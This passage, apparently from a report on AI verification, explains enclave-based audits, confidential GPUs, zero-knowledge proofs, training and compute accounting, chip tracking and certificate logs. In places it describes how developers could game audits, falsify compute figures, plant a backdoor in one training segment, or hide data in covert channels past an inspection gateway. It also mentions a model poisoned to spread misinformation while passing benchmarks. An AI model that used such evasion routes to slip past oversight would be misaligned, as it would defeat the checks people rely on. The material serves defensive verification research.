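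A developer might also run the audit on 20 slightly different versions and keep the one with the best score. The enclave publishes its own result, but the machine's operator can cut its network connection first. The auditor has to supply the encrypted test for every run, so it can count the runs and should report the number along with R.

#### Keeping the model and the test secret

Neither side has to show its files to the other, so the developer can't read the test and train its next model on it, and the auditor can't copy the weights. Limiting the output to one overall result helps protect the weights, because test code with unlimited output could send them out.

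OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has piloted secure enclaves with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations of this kind. The institute has an especially good reason to keep its tests secret, since some questions about weapons are sensitive. Schnabl and colleagues cite OpenMined's work from 2023 as an earlier use of TEEs in evaluation, though they consider it neither general nor reproducible enough. A private evaluation covers only the audit step. To help the hospital, the developer would also have to serve the model from an enclave that checks the model's hash.

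#### Audits that don't fit in an enclave

Much of A's work, such as interviewing staff, can't run in an enclave, but the service step doesn't depend on how A reached its conclusion. A can spend three months auditing a model in the ordinary way and then sign a statement about H, and the service enclave can load only weights whose hash is H. The developer gets a thorough audit, and the hospital still gets proof of which weights produce its answers.

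The hash has to cover more than the main weights to catch the configuration drift described earlier. Most AI services add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation, and many add filters, tools or small sets of extra weights. Bicakci describes a confidential service on Microsoft's Azure whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A's certificate should list the same things.

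A developer that revises its system prompt every week would need a new signature every week, which makes updates more work. The auditor could rerun its automated tests overnight, sign the new version if the results stay within limits it had set in advance, and save the full audit for new weights. The certificate would have to state which kind of check each version received.

### What the prototype cost

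Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, quantized to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same quantized model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
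|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

A token is a piece of text, about four characters on average in these tests. At the enclave's speed, a 300-token reply takes nearly three minutes. Generating 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU. An auditor might accept the enclave's speed for a single test, but it is too slow for a popular chatbot.

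The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU, but the isolation itself accounts for little of this. With four cores in each case, the enclave was only 10% slower. It cost 2.2 times as much because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice as large, with the other half left for the host. The remaining factor of nearly 22 is the difference between ordinary processors and a GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is this second factor alone, without the cost of the enclave.)

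Other measurements support this explanation. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors and found that TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10%. On NVIDIA's H100 GPUs the loss was 4–8%, and it shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once.

#### What confidential GPUs have changed

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Newer tests suggest a much smaller overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. With well-configured software, turning it on reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard software, some workloads lost 30–40%.

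The difference comes mostly from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. In confidential mode, each instruction crosses an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of text generation, which needs about 181 instructions, and it took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When they recorded the instructions in advance and sent them as a single package, the slowdown fell to 4%. When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also takes time, which better software can reduce but not eliminate.

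Yin and Wang (2026) found larger losses of 13–27% on two other Blackwell systems, and also attributed them to the connection between the processor and the GPU. Both pairs work for companies involved in confidential computing, so an independent test would be useful. But even a 27% loss raises the cost per token by only about 37%, far less than the prototype's factor of 48. Asad and Grunseid did not test security or measure how long attestation takes. The service needs to hash the weights only when it loads them, so hashing adds no overhead to each reply.

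Model size is also less of an obstacle now. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that confidential computing could not span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. NVIDIA has since released a mode that protects eight H100 or H200 GPUs together, although it leaves the links between them unencrypted to save time. Its Blackwell systems encrypt those links, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across 72 of its newer Rubin GPUs. These protections don't stop the physical attacks described in the previous section, but cost is no longer a good reason for a large AI company to refuse.

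#### How much the attested score means

A small test gives an uncertain score even when the attestation is perfect. The prototype's toxicity rate of 2.4% came from 12 toxic replies in 500 trials, so the true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be between about 1.2% and 4.2%. Copies quantized to 2 and 8 bits gave 10 and 11 toxic replies, but these differences are far too small to show whether quantization made the model safer or less safe. This is another reason for A's certificate to state the number of trials.

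### Proof that a safeguard ran

Auditors have to repeat a full audit when the model changes. Jin and colleagues propose attesting instead to a guardrail, the screening program mentioned earlier. The enclave's measured software includes the public guardrail and passes every message between the user and the developer's private agent through it. The agent can reach a language model only through this software. The chip signs a hash of each exchange, so the user can check that the public guardrail handled it, without learning how the agent works.

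Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They calculated that the enclave added 34% to response times on average. The increase ranged from 25% to 38% on individual tasks, mostly because of encryption and the detour network traffic takes to leave the enclave. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as one that could run the agent without an enclave, which cost about 1 cent.

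As an earlier section described, the checks caught every simulated act of tampering, but Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Its F1 score for unsafe content was 0.56. F1 combines the share of warnings that were correct, *P*, which was 59%, with the share of unsafe examples caught, *C*:

F1 = 2*PC* / (*P* + *C*) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

Every unsafe message that got through would have a valid attestation that the guardrail had checked it.

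A dishonest developer could test harmful replies against the guardrail until some pass, because the guardrail has to be public for users to compute its measurement. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof and still misleads its users. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety, and they recommend that users accept only guardrails that the research community considers good practice.

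Two details of the experiment show that an attestation can easily cover less than a user assumes. Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, which sent text to an external service and received a verdict. The attestation therefore proves that the software asked for a verdict, but not which model gave it. Users have the same problem verifying the guardrail that they had verifying the chatbot. In the demonstration on Telegram, a messaging app, the signed data contained the agent's reply but not the user's question, so someone could present a genuine signed "No" as the answer to a question the agent was never asked.

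The hospital should therefore ask for both kinds of evidence. The attestation can show that a filter with a specific hash ran on every reply, and A's tests can show how often that filter fails.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs such a system for consumers. Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, Apple publishes every production version of the server software for inspection, and each server attests to the version it is running. The user's device checks that version before sending data, so if Apple switched to unpublished software, devices would refuse to use the server.

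The system's most useful lesson for AI certification is probably that people benefit from these checks without knowing what a hash is. A hospital's software could similarly reject any AI server that doesn't present an approved hash, and staff would see only an error message.

But Apple designed the system to keep requests private, and it doesn't attach an auditor's test results to a model's replies. Apple also makes the servers' chips, writes their software, runs the data centres and makes the device that does the checking. Only the outside researchers who examine the published software are independent. Signal, a messaging service, divided the roles more in 2017, when its app began to verify the server code that looks up users' contacts. Signal ran the service, but Intel's hardware provided the attestation. The hospital should go further and get its checking software from someone other than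 the AI company, because the company could weaken its own check as easily as it could change the model.

### Repeating an audit on several makers' hardware

Running the audit on several makers' hardware, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely.

Suppose each platform has an independent 5% chance of being broken. A relying party that requires every platform to report the same result is deceived only if all of them are broken, but one broken platform is enough to leak the files.

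| Platforms used | Chance that all are broken, so a false result can pass | Chance that at least one is broken, so files can leak |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

The numbers are invented, but the two risks will always move in opposite directions. The improvement in the middle column is lost if the relying party accepts whichever attestation the developer offers. The developer then needs to break only the weakest platform, and the chance of deception with three platforms also rises to 14.3%. Browsers made the same mistake when they accepted a certificate from any root on their list.

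Who bears the risk of a leak depends on who runs the machines. If the developer hosts all three, its weights are hardly more exposed than before, but it has three chances to read the auditor's secret test. If outside companies host them, the weights are at risk too. An auditor could reduce its risk by using new questions for each audit, since a leak after the audit would then do little harm. A developer can't replace its weights so easily, so it might agree to use several platforms for a one-day audit but serve customers from only one.

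Scores may also differ between platforms when nobody is cheating. In the prototype's three runs without a GPU, the same quantized model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on the knowledge test. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. The auditor should therefore decide before the test how large a difference it will accept. Too narrow a margin will reject honest results, but widening it makes cheating harder to detect.

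### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs could do without trusted hardware altogether. Such a proof shows that a calculation gave a certain output without revealing its private inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment *C*, which fixes the weights *w* but conceals them, much like a hash. It also rewrites the model's calculations as a very large set of equations. For each prompt *x* and reply *y*, it then produces a proof of this statement:

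There are weights *w* such that *C* = Commit(*w*) and *y* = Model(*w*, *x*).

The hospital can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If A has confirmed that *C* belongs to the model it audited, the hospital knows that the audited weights produced the reply. If the reply involves chance, the statement being proved must also include the random numbers. Opening its servers and reading every signal inside them won't help the developer forge a proof.

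The hospital would have to trust some well-studied mathematics and the program that checks the proofs, instead of a chip maker, a cloud company or whoever guards the servers. Some proof systems also need a one-time set-up, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from it could forge proofs. The hospital would depend on A's judgement as much as before.

| | Confidential GPU | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
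| Whom the hospital must trust about which model replied | The chip maker, whoever has physical access, and whoever reviewed the software | The mathematics, the checking program and, in some systems, whoever ran the set-up |
| Who can read the prompt | Nobody outside the enclave, if the hardware holds | The developer, which needs it to produce the reply |
| Cost for large language models | 1–3% of throughput with well-configured software, and 13–27% in less favourable tests | Far too high for routine use |

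Privacy matters to the hospital because its prompts contain patient records. Homomorphic encryption would let the developer compute on the records without decrypting them, but Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times and note that it doesn't prove the calculation was correct.

Zero-knowledge proofs are improving but remain slow. In 2024 a team at the University of Waterloo reported that its system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Bicakci, writing in April 2026, considers such proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters and treats them as a medium- to long-term prospect. Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the weights first. The proof then applies to the rounded copy, and A has to show that its audit does too, as it must for a quantized model.

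Spot checks could make these proofs practical sooner. The developer would sign every exchange as it happened, including the prompt, the reply, the random numbers and *C*, and customers would keep the signed copies. An auditor would later pick copies at random and demand a proof for each. If 1% of the replies had come from another model, the chance that 300 proofs would miss them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 75 hours of computing, which is practical for an occasional check on a model of that size. The largest commercial models would need much more. The developer must also be unable to predict which exchanges the auditor will pick, and the hospital would have to agree to show the auditor any of its exchanges that were picked.

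## Attesting to training runs and computing power

A proof that a reply came from the audited weights covers only those weights. The developer could have a second, more capable model that no auditor has seen, and every certificate for the first model would still pass verification.

A developer could sign a list of all its models, but the signature would not show whether the list was complete, because model weights are files, which are easier to hide than chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, so if outsiders knew how many chips a developer had and what each had been used for, they could work out how much computing power remained for a secret model. They would need one record that links each declared model to the run that produced it, and another that covers all other use of the chips.

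### Linking a model to its training data

Mithril Security, a company that works on secure enclaves, altered an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it spread misinformation without failing standard benchmarks. *AICert v1.0* (Millet) describes the tool the company built in response. AICert hashes the training code, settings and data, then the finished weights, and puts all the hashes on one model card, which a virtual Trusted Platform Module signs. Anyone with the training inputs can recompute the hashes and compare them.

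The trial version covers only fine-tuning, so the card begins with a base model whose origin may be unknown. Millet also claims that AICert lets a company prove it did not train on copyrighted or biased data. That claim is too strong if the data is secret, because a hash doesn't reveal what the dataset contains.

Very large datasets cause a further difficulty. They don't fit in a TEE's protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the machine's operator controls, and the training software fetches records in random order. An operator could let the software hash the dataset and then change records before training used them. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, solve this by hashing each record at the moment the software reads it. A chain of hashes like the TPM's would give a different result for each random order, so they use an incremental multiset hash, which multiplies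 the hashes of the individual records:

MSH = h(*b*₁) × h(*b*₂) × … × h(*b*ₙ) modulo *q*

Here *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the records and *q* is a prime number 2,048 bits long. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order. If the prime is 97 and the record hashes are 12, 30 and 41, the product is 14,760, which leaves a remainder of 16. If the operator replaces the second record with one whose hash is 31, the remainder becomes 23. The system hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so an operator who supplies record 7 when the software asked for record 3 also changes the result.

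For a training run, the processor signs hashes of the model's architecture, the dataset, the settings, the tokenizer and the finished weights, along with the GPU's attestation. Similar signed statements cover data preparation, fine-tuning, quantization, benchmark scores and replies to users. The statements form a chain, as in the Attestable Audits protocol, but a longer one, so a verifier can trace a reply back to the training data. The system can also attest to a statistic about a secret dataset, so outsiders can learn the statistic without seeing the data.

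Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system on an Intel TDX machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The table compares the system with the same protected machine without the extra records. In the first three rows, the dataset stays on disk.

| Task | Without records | With records | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 on a collection of books | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
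| Preparing 1% of the book collection | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |
| One reply from Llama 3.1 | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 199% |
| A session of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |

(The paper's own percentages are lower because they divide the extra time by the total time.) Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the task, so it adds a large percentage only when the task is quick. The single reply took three times as long because the system hashed all the weights first, which a real service would do once, at start-up.

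This overhead is low enough for training, but the test was very small. The version of GPT-2 used has 124 million parameters and fits on one GPU, whereas leading models train on thousands of GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work. They also exclude physical attacks, so a developer that had extracted a key from its own server could forge the whole record.

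### Re-running parts of the run

Another method doesn't depend on the developer's chips at all. The verifier repeats a few randomly chosen pieces of the training and checks that they give the same result. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea, and *SciCheck* (2026) has a recent version:

1. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at regular intervals. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
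2. It combines the hashes of the checkpoints into a single hash and publishes it.
3. A random number that did not exist before publication determines which segments the verifier will check.
4. For each of these, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the same data and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

Publishing the hash first stops the developer from preparing honest records only for the segments it knows the verifier will check.

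Repeating a segment of training will rarely reproduce the developer's checkpoint exactly. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and the small differences accumulate. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports differences even between runs with the same starting model, random seed and settings. *SciCheck* therefore measures the distance between the repeated segment's final weights and the developer's checkpoint, as a fraction of how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 50 units and the two results are 1 unit apart, the error is 2%. The verifier has to allow for some error, and a dishonest developer can try to stay within that allowance.

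The verifier could demand exact repeatability instead, but *Proof-of-Learning* found that this slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes that the developer log rounding decisions for another machine to follow.

Sampling catches large deceptions much better than small ones. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50. If the developer invented 100 of the 1,000, the chance of missing them all is about 0.5%. If it tampered with only one, perhaps to plant a backdoor, the chance of missing it is 95%. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) therefore adds tests that require little enough computation to run on every segment. It also checks for unusual jumps in the model's error rate and in the distance its weights move.

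*SciCheck* saves storage by letting the developer delete every segment that the draw did not select. But if a deleted segment later comes to look suspicious, nobody can check it.

Developers may object more to the loss of secrecy, since the verifier needs the weights, the data and the training method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which it calls "a tall order". Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal less, but Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG11, an older image model. Training a language model takes many thousands of steps.

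### A computing account

Even if every declared run is genuine, some chips may have been training something else. A computing account compares the work the chips could have done with the work the developer declares. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula that a cloud company could apply to each customer:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds

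Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 30 days:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

The developer declares one training run of 8 × 10^24 operations. That leaves about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or 23% of the total, for it to explain. In the same month, 2,300 of the chips would perform that many operations.

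The unexplained computing power may have gone to legitimate work, since developers also use chips to answer customers, run experiments and restart failed runs. The verifier can re-run samples of this work too. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the limit in force. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed treaties that would ban training above a certain size. The strictest sets the limit at 10^24 operations, which the gap exceeds, and the most permissive at 10^27, more than 400 times the gap.

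A developer that supplied all these figures itself could make the gap disappear, so each needs separate evidence.

| Input | How the developer could falsify it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Omit 2,000 chips, which hides 2.1 × 10^24 operations | Sales records, chip identities and inspections |
| Peak speed | Quote the speed for 16-bit numbers but train with 8-bit numbers, which many AI chips process about twice as fast | Attestation of the chip model, and re-runs that confirm the number format |
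| Utilisation | Report 31% instead of 40%, which closes the gap almost completely | Meters that the developer can't alter |
| Active time | Claim that the chips were idle for a week, which closes it completely | Power and network records |
| Declared run | Exaggerate its size, so that secret work appears to be part of it | Re-runs of sampled segments |

Utilisation is probably the hardest to establish. If the verifier knows it only to within five percentage points, the total could be wrong by 1.3 × 10^24 operations in either direction, which is more than the strictest proposed limit.

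Power use provides a rough check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings can be converted into approximate operation counts but can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. It cites software that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model from power, network and chip activity. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads the training over several providers. Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to work poorly against a state trying to disguise its work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses disguised training with recordings of the current that NVIDIA H200 GPUs draw, including periods when training was hidden within work declared as serving customers.

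A developer can also evade a record of computing use that covers only one company by splitting the work. It could rent 3,000 chips from each of four cloud companies, and none would see a large run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that cloud companies share their customers' totals.

### Putting the meter inside the hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a meter that the chip's owner can't alter. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" without revealing the exact number. Processors in different enclosures could combine their records to cover a run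 that uses thousands of chips.

If someone opened the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor needs its own reliable clock, which many TEEs lack, and must resist attackers who get through the enclosure.

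Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this design, called FlexHEG, is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

FlexHEG is one of several ideas for enforcing or checking rules through hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys these ideas, following a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers. Besides records of training, it discusses chips that prove which other chips they are connected to, report their location, or stop working without a valid licence. For all of these, it lists privacy, cost, the time needed for production and resistance to tampering by states as unsolved problems.

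Limiting the connections between chips is a cruder approach, but it may be easier. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer text questions send out little. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips but very slow connections out of it. The group could then serve customers but not take part efficiently in a large training run. They think this would need only physical inspection and minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The verifier could also exclude these chips when accounting for large runs, which would avoid much of the work of measuring utilisation.

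### Chip tracking in 2026

The United States has moved towards tracking where chips are, mainly to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

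The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account.

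The March version of the bill accepts periodic inspections as one alternative to electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, so that companies can't move the evidence first, as PIP did.

On November 30, before Congress had acted, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on each server that sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, with cryptographic attestation on the two newest generations of chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines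 attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to use it.

Location is only one part of an account of computing use. The most important part is how heavily each GPU is working, which Fleet Intelligence also records, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. But the customer installs and manages the program, so a verifier would need proof that the customer had not altered its readings.

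### Chips outside the account

Accounting for every known chip doesn't help if the developer or its government has a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

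Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 GPUs, and missed all four sites below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 GPUs resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 GPUs fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs can't be ruled out if its owner is hiding it. An H100 is about as fast as the chips in the earlier example, so a hidden site with 10,000 of them could perform 10^25 operations in a month, more than the declared run.

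One proposal is to track chips from the factory, so that inspectors have to search only for those made before the scheme began. This is possible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Employees may also report secret sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines monitoring on and off the chip with checks that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes.

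The problem will probably grow, because better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Any limit on computing power therefore has to fall over time to stay useful, and smaller secret sites then become a danger.

### Power over other people's chips

A chip that enforces rules gives power to whoever writes the rules. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such hardware for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activity, and companies worry that it could expose their trade secrets. A foreign customer might reasonably refuse to build a hospital network or military computers with chips that the US government could switch off.

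Petrie and colleagues reply that the hardware could simply sign reports that the owner chooses to share, without enforcing anything. If it did enforce rules, the owner could have the power to change them, or several states would have to agree to any change. The design would be open for inspection, and nobody could trigger the self-destruct circuit remotely. NVIDIA makes a similar argument about Fleet Intelligence, which can observe chips but cannot disable them.

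These replies don't fully remove the danger. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive a firmware update every three months or so. Whoever signs the updates could disable the chips by not signing one. Requiring several states to sign would prevent one of them from abusing this power, but any state whose signature was essential could still shut down everyone's chips by refusing. As with roots for certificates, requiring only two signatures out of three, for example, would avoid that veto.

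Cost is a smaller objection to some methods than to others. Repeating 5% of the run in the example would take about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 12 days on 1,000 of the same chips. A company that has just used 10,000 chips for a month can afford that. New hardware costs more and takes years to replace what is already installed. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be quicker, but an enclosure can't reveal whether the owner had already tampered with the chip inside. Network-based methods avoid both problems because they treat every chip in the building as untrusted.

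### A root that neither rival controls

If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs and each wanted to check the other's data centres, neither would be likely to accept meters that depend on certification by the other's manufacturers. A government that can compel a manufacturer to sign could break the agreement and still certify that it had complied.

A jointly designed chip could solve this only if both sides were sure that the factory had made what they designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey that found no single inspection method sufficient against a highly capable state. Such a state could, for example, change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, and no later update would repair them.

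Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that avoids the shared chip and does not require either side to trust the other's electronics. It places a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. If China is inspecting an American data centre, a Chinese processor in the gateway hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to China. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, gives the Americans a copy of everything the processor sends, so they can confirm it is not leaking their secrets. An American device then controls the timing of the hashes, in case the processor hides messages in the pauses, and another splitter lets the Chinese check that this device has not changed the hashes.

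The data centre's operator might also hide messages in unused parts of the outgoing traffic, so the gateway overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, with a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they match. If China's number is 1011 and America's is 0110, the result is 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as either side chose its number at random.

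Later, the Chinese inspectors pick hashes at random, and the Americans must supply the original data to a secure facility that replays the work. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested a demonstration device, which they expect to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

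The gateway would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself. Some results could still leak, because AI replies contain a little randomness that a replay can't fully check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this randomness could hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making AI calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have recently made progress on that.

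The two governments would still have to agree on where to replay the work and who may enter the building. They would also need inspections like those proposed for AAL-4, because one unnoticed cable or radio transmitter would let traffic bypass the gateway.

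## Logging, expiry and revocation

A signed statement about a training run, a chip or a model describes its subject at the time of signing. It may have been false even then, because the signer made a mistake or an intruder used the key, or it may have become false a week later, when the developer changed the service. The signature verifies in all these cases, so the hospital has to learn of the problem some other way. On the web, public logs expose false certificates and issuers can revoke them, but revocation has worked so badly that browser makers now require certificates to expire sooner.

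### How a public log works

After the DigiNotar break-in, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates that authorities issue. Domain owners can use the logs to discover certificates they never requested, but the logs don't verify that a certificate is correct. According to Cloudflare, many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two logs have signed for it.

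Under the procedure in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, the authority can send a preliminary version of the certificate to a log. The log checks that the certificate leads back to an accepted root, which keeps out junk, and returns a signed timestamp for the authority to put in the final certificate. The timestamp commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within a fixed period. If that period is 24 hours, a false certificate could be in use for up to 48 hours before anyone can find it, because the log may also return a summary that is 24 hours old.

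An ordinary public list would not be enough, since its keeper could quietly delete an entry. The log therefore arranges its entries in a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes them again until only one is left. With seven entries, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 7 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*, *j* |
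| Pairs | *g* = H(*a* ∥ *b*), *h* = H(*c* ∥ *d*), *i* = H(*e* ∥ *f*), with *j* left over |
| Pairs of pairs | *k* = H(*g* ∥ *h*), *l* = H(*i* ∥ *j*) |
| Root hash | H(*k* ∥ *l*) |

Before hashing, the log puts one marker in front of an entry and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The log signs the root hash together with the number of entries and the time to produce a signed tree head. Changing or deleting any entry would change the root hash.

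To prove that entry 4 is in the tree, the log sends an inclusion proof containing only *c*, *g* and *l*. The hospital's software hashes the entry to get *d*, combines *d* with *c* to get *h*, combines *h* with *g* to get *k*, and combines *k* with *l* to get the root hash. If this matches the root hash in the signed tree head, the log contains the entry.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. If the hospital saved the tree head when the log had six entries, the saved root hash is H(*k* ∥ *i*). The log now sends *i*, *j* and *k*. The software computes H(*k* ∥ *i*) and compares it with the saved root hash. It then computes *l* from *i* and *j* and compares H(*k* ∥ *l*) with the new root hash. Both will match only if the first six entries are unchanged.

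These proofs stay small because each extra hash doubles the number of entries an inclusion proof can cover. Thirty hashes cover 2^30 entries, or about a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 960 bytes long, whereas the hashes of all the entries would fill about 34 gigabytes. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 31 hashes. For an AI scheme with 10,000 certificates, an inclusion proof would need only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

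### Who reads the log

Logs expose false certificates only if someone checks them. The twelve certificates that Fina issued for 1.1.1.1 were all in public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs a log and sells a monitoring service, missed them for 18 months. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It also could not adequately filter out the many legitimate certificates issued for Cloudflare's own names, so staff had not turned on alerts for all those names. In September 2025, Cloudflare misjudged two outside reports before acting on a third. About 18 hours after Cloudflare contacted it, Fina revoked the three certificates that were still valid. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a later filter that removes alerts for certificates Cloudflare itself manages.

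AI certificates would be easier to monitor than web certificates because there would be far fewer of them, but the developers they name would have less reason to look for false ones. A company wants to find false web certificates in its name because they harm it, whereas a developer benefits from a false certificate that its model passed an audit. An auditor would notice a certificate signed with its stolen key, but would not report one that it had signed dishonestly. The supervisor should therefore read every log entry and compare it with the audits it has assigned.

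The log should also record the start of each audit. Otherwise a developer could commission five audits and publish only the most favourable. The log could hold just a hash of the details until the model's release, to avoid revealing the model early.

#### A log with two histories

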